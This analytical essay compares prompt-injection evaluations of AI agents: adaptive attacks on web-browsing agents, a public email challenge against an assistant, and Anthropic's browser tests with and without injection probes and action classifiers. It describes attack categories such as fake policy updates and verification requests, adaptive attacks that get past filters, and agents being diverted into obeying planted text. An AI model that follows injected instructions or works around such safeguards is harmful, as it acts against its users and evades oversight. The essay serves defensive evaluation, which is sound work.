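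Some of the rise must come from having 64 tries instead of one, and Chen and colleagues didn't report what happens if the original text is submitted 64 times. Their attacker also had two major advantages that someone attacking a stranger's browser would lack. The sandbox returned to the same state after each failure, and the model that analysed the failures could read the agent's whole run. The figures in the second column are therefore closer to what an attacker could achieve on a private copy of the agent.

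The last column covers goals that require changing files, messages or other data, rather than changing what the agent tells the user. Attacks on Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 succeeded much less often on these goals. A buyer worried about unauthorised payments would care mostly about this column, while one worried about biased product advice would care more about the other goals, on which attacks succeeded 40.57% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5.

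The success rate also depends on what counts as success. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked each model to say whether a page contained an injection, and also gave it an ordinary task on that page. Sonnet 5 both recognised the injection and followed it on 19.74% of pages, almost ten times the 2.05% in the table. The rates probably differ because a language model judged whether the agent had followed the injection in the separate test, while the table counts only attacks that met every condition of the attacker's goal. WASP found a similar gap between how often agents were diverted and how often attacks were completed. Using the higher rate in the mass-attack formula would raise the predicted number of compromises by the same factor of almost ten.

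These real texts don't show whether their writers adapted them to particular agents. Chen and colleagues had to add categories for fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override the user's preferences, because they saw these so often on live sites. Attacks on the web are evidently more varied than a list of phrases about ignoring instructions would cover. But that variety could come from many people each writing one text, and the collection method misses any injection that neither the classifier nor the phrase list detected.

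Documented exploits of commercial products can't settle the question either. Dziemian and colleagues cite six works from 2024 and 2025, four of them by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, as evidence that indirect injection works against systems in real use. But a successful exploit alone doesn't show how many attempts failed first or how many other users an attacker could have reached with the same text.

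### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The result of a June 2026 public challenge looks like the opposite of Chen and colleagues'. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test copy of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, gave it some secrets and invited people to try to extract them by email. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded.

The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, modify its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere on the basis of an email.

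The 6,000 emails were not independent attempts of equal quality. If they had been, zero successes would mean the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. The average participant sent three emails, which leaves little room for learning from failures, and a few strong attackers may have mattered more than the other 1,900 or so people combined. Willison also points out that 6,000 failures don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

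The challenge also tested only one scenario with one goal, which the assistant's instructions explicitly prohibited. Opus 4.5 withstood the attacks in most of the Arena's scenarios, so it isn't surprising that a similar model did so in this one. An assistant whose user had asked it to do whatever certain emails requested would have found attacks harder to resist, as Ma and colleagues found with their open-ended tasks.

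Other tests of the same model gave very different results. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with thinking on, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. A reader who knew only about the email challenge would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a graphical interface.

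The challenge shows how conspicuous a long attack can be. The attempts cost $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the assistant's account because too many emails were arriving. A real attacker who sent thousands of emails to one company's agent would have run into the same obstacle, probably much earlier. This helps the operator if the attacker has only weak attack texts, but not much if the first email contains a strong one.

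### Browser agents with and without safeguards

The third position is that safeguards can matter more than the model. Anthropic's browser tests allow a direct comparison by running agents in Claude Cowork, one of its products, with and without safeguards. The tests use 129 simulated web environments in which professional red-teamers get ten attempts each. Anthropic selected the environments so that the agent always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the attack worked. In the version with safeguards, "auto mode" adds probes that look for injections in the material the agent reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

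These are the results in the Opus 5 card, with thinking on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
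| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of successful attacks from about 400 to one. Without safeguards, the most vulnerable model failed 34 times as often as the most resistant one, so adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 made a bigger difference than switching from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5.

VentureBeat, reporting on Opus 4.8's own card from May 2026, says that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.08% in the later card is also a share of attempts, but the safeguards probably changed between the two tests, so the 0.5% and the 0.08% shouldn't be treated as measurements of the same system.

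The Decoder reported the Opus 5 results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and explained that the zero applies only with auto mode on. Even with auto mode on, the headline overstates the result. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%, or higher if the attempts in each scenario resembled one another. A rate of 0.2% would still mean 200 compromises a day in the mass-attack example. Anthropic ran the test itself and doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks to get past auto mode. If they wrote them against the unprotected model, the zero is partly a static result, and the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke are a reason for caution.

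Even without safeguards, the successful attacks on Opus 5 were concentrated in a few scenarios. The 3.70% average amounts to about 48 successes, all in 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts worked. In each of the other 118 scenarios, all ten attempts failed. An attacker whose goal falls in one of those 11 scenarios wouldn't need many attempts.

Auto mode combines two defences, and the probes alone do less. Anthropic also tested them with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts per scenario:

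| Setting and model (with thinking) | Attempts that succeeded, without and with probes | Scenarios broken, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 8, 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1, 1 of 14 |

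The probes reduced the share of successful attempts in every row, but in two rows the attacker broke more scenarios with the probes on, probably by chance. For Opus 4.8 in coding, the probes cut the per-attempt success rate by two thirds, which is a large gain for an operator worried about mass attacks. But the attacker still broke 15 of 40 scenarios, which is a poor result for an operator worried about a persistent attacker.

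The quality of a safeguard also changes over time. Anthropic reported that in an older browser test with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A customer who knew only that the product had safeguards could not have known whether the rate was 7.6% or 1.4%.

Anthropic says that Cowork always runs the probes, even outside auto mode, so the unprotected figures don't apply to Cowork users. But VentureBeat points out that developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API get the model without the probes. For those developers, 31.5% was the more relevant figure for Opus 4.8 if their agents worked in a browser and they added no protection of their own.

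Filters also raise false alarms, which attack success rates don't measure. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model they tried as a detector, flagged about 14%. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, the small detector would raise some 1,700 false alarms for every page that contains one. The clean pages in the benchmark may be harder to judge than typical ones, so the real ratio could be lower. Still, an operator who gets too many false alarms might make the filter less sensitive or turn it off, and so lose the protection measured in the tests. Anthropic's browser results don't include how often auto mode blocks legitimate work.

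Permissions can limit the harm from an injection even when nothing detects it. If an agent must ask the user before any payment, an injection has to fool the agent, and the user then has to approve the payment. If the agent can't make payments at all, the success rate for payment attacks is irrelevant. The same 500 compromises a day could mean 500 misleading summaries or, at a hypothetical $1,000 each, $500,000 in stolen payments. None of the scores discussed so far distinguishes between these outcomes.

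### Ranking models and predicting harm

A test can be good at identifying the safer of two models and still be a poor predictor of how much harm either will cause. CAISI's claim that competitions help users compare models depends only on whether competitions can identify the safer model.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that adaptive attacks are better for ranking models that resist most fixed attacks. With the original texts, GPT-5.5 failed on five of the 1,024 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 failed on six each, a difference too small to rank them. After up to 64 attempts, GPT-5.5 had failed on 65% of tasks, Haiku 4.5 on 79% and Kimi K2 on 95%. The adaptive ranking also seems consistent across tasks, since all six other models also failed on 284 of the roughly 314 tasks on which Sonnet 5 eventually failed.

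Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model under adaptive attack but ranked only fourth against the original texts, on which it failed about four times as often as GPT-5.5. These results suggest that GPT-5.5 is safer for an agent that mostly meets unrevised web text, and that Sonnet 5 is safer for one that a skilled attacker has targeted. More data wouldn't necessarily produce a single ranking, because the two tests involve different attackers.

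Rankings also change with the agent's job. Within 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark, Mythos 5 failed less than half as often as Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed about 32 times as often per attempt as Sonnet 5. The benchmark would have misled a company that used it to choose between the two as a browser agent, although it may have been accurate for the jobs it covered.

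VentureBeat found that developers' own figures can't be used to rank companies. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Anthropic reported that red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 in a browser. The 3.7% failure rate implied by OpenAI's score isn't comparable with Anthropic's 31.5%, because the attacks and settings differed and OpenAI's test was fixed while Anthropic's was adaptive. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for attack success rates for each setting, with and without safeguards, and to run their own tests before release.

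To estimate the level of harm, an operator needs to know at least how often its agents encounter injections, how often those particular injections work with the safeguards on, what the attackers want, and what the agents have permission to do. A per-attempt rate helps estimate how often injections work, and success within a budget does the same for a persistent attacker if the budget is realistic. Coverage from an open competition is the hardest to use because it pools the attempts of hundreds of people, and few agents will face that many attackers working on one known goal.

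To check whether either score predicts harm, researchers would have to compare models' scores with the number of incidents per million inputs, among agents with similar permissions and safeguards. Khodayari and colleagues counted injections on web pages, and Chen and colleagues tested real injections in a sandbox, but neither group measured what happened to the deployed agents that had read those pages. The companies that run agents are best placed to find out, since they have records of what their agents read and did next.

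Even incident counts would be incomplete. Dziemian and colleagues warn that records of an agent's actions are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. If the counts came from users' complaints, a model that mentioned suspicious text after a successful attack would seem to fail more often than one that did not mention it.
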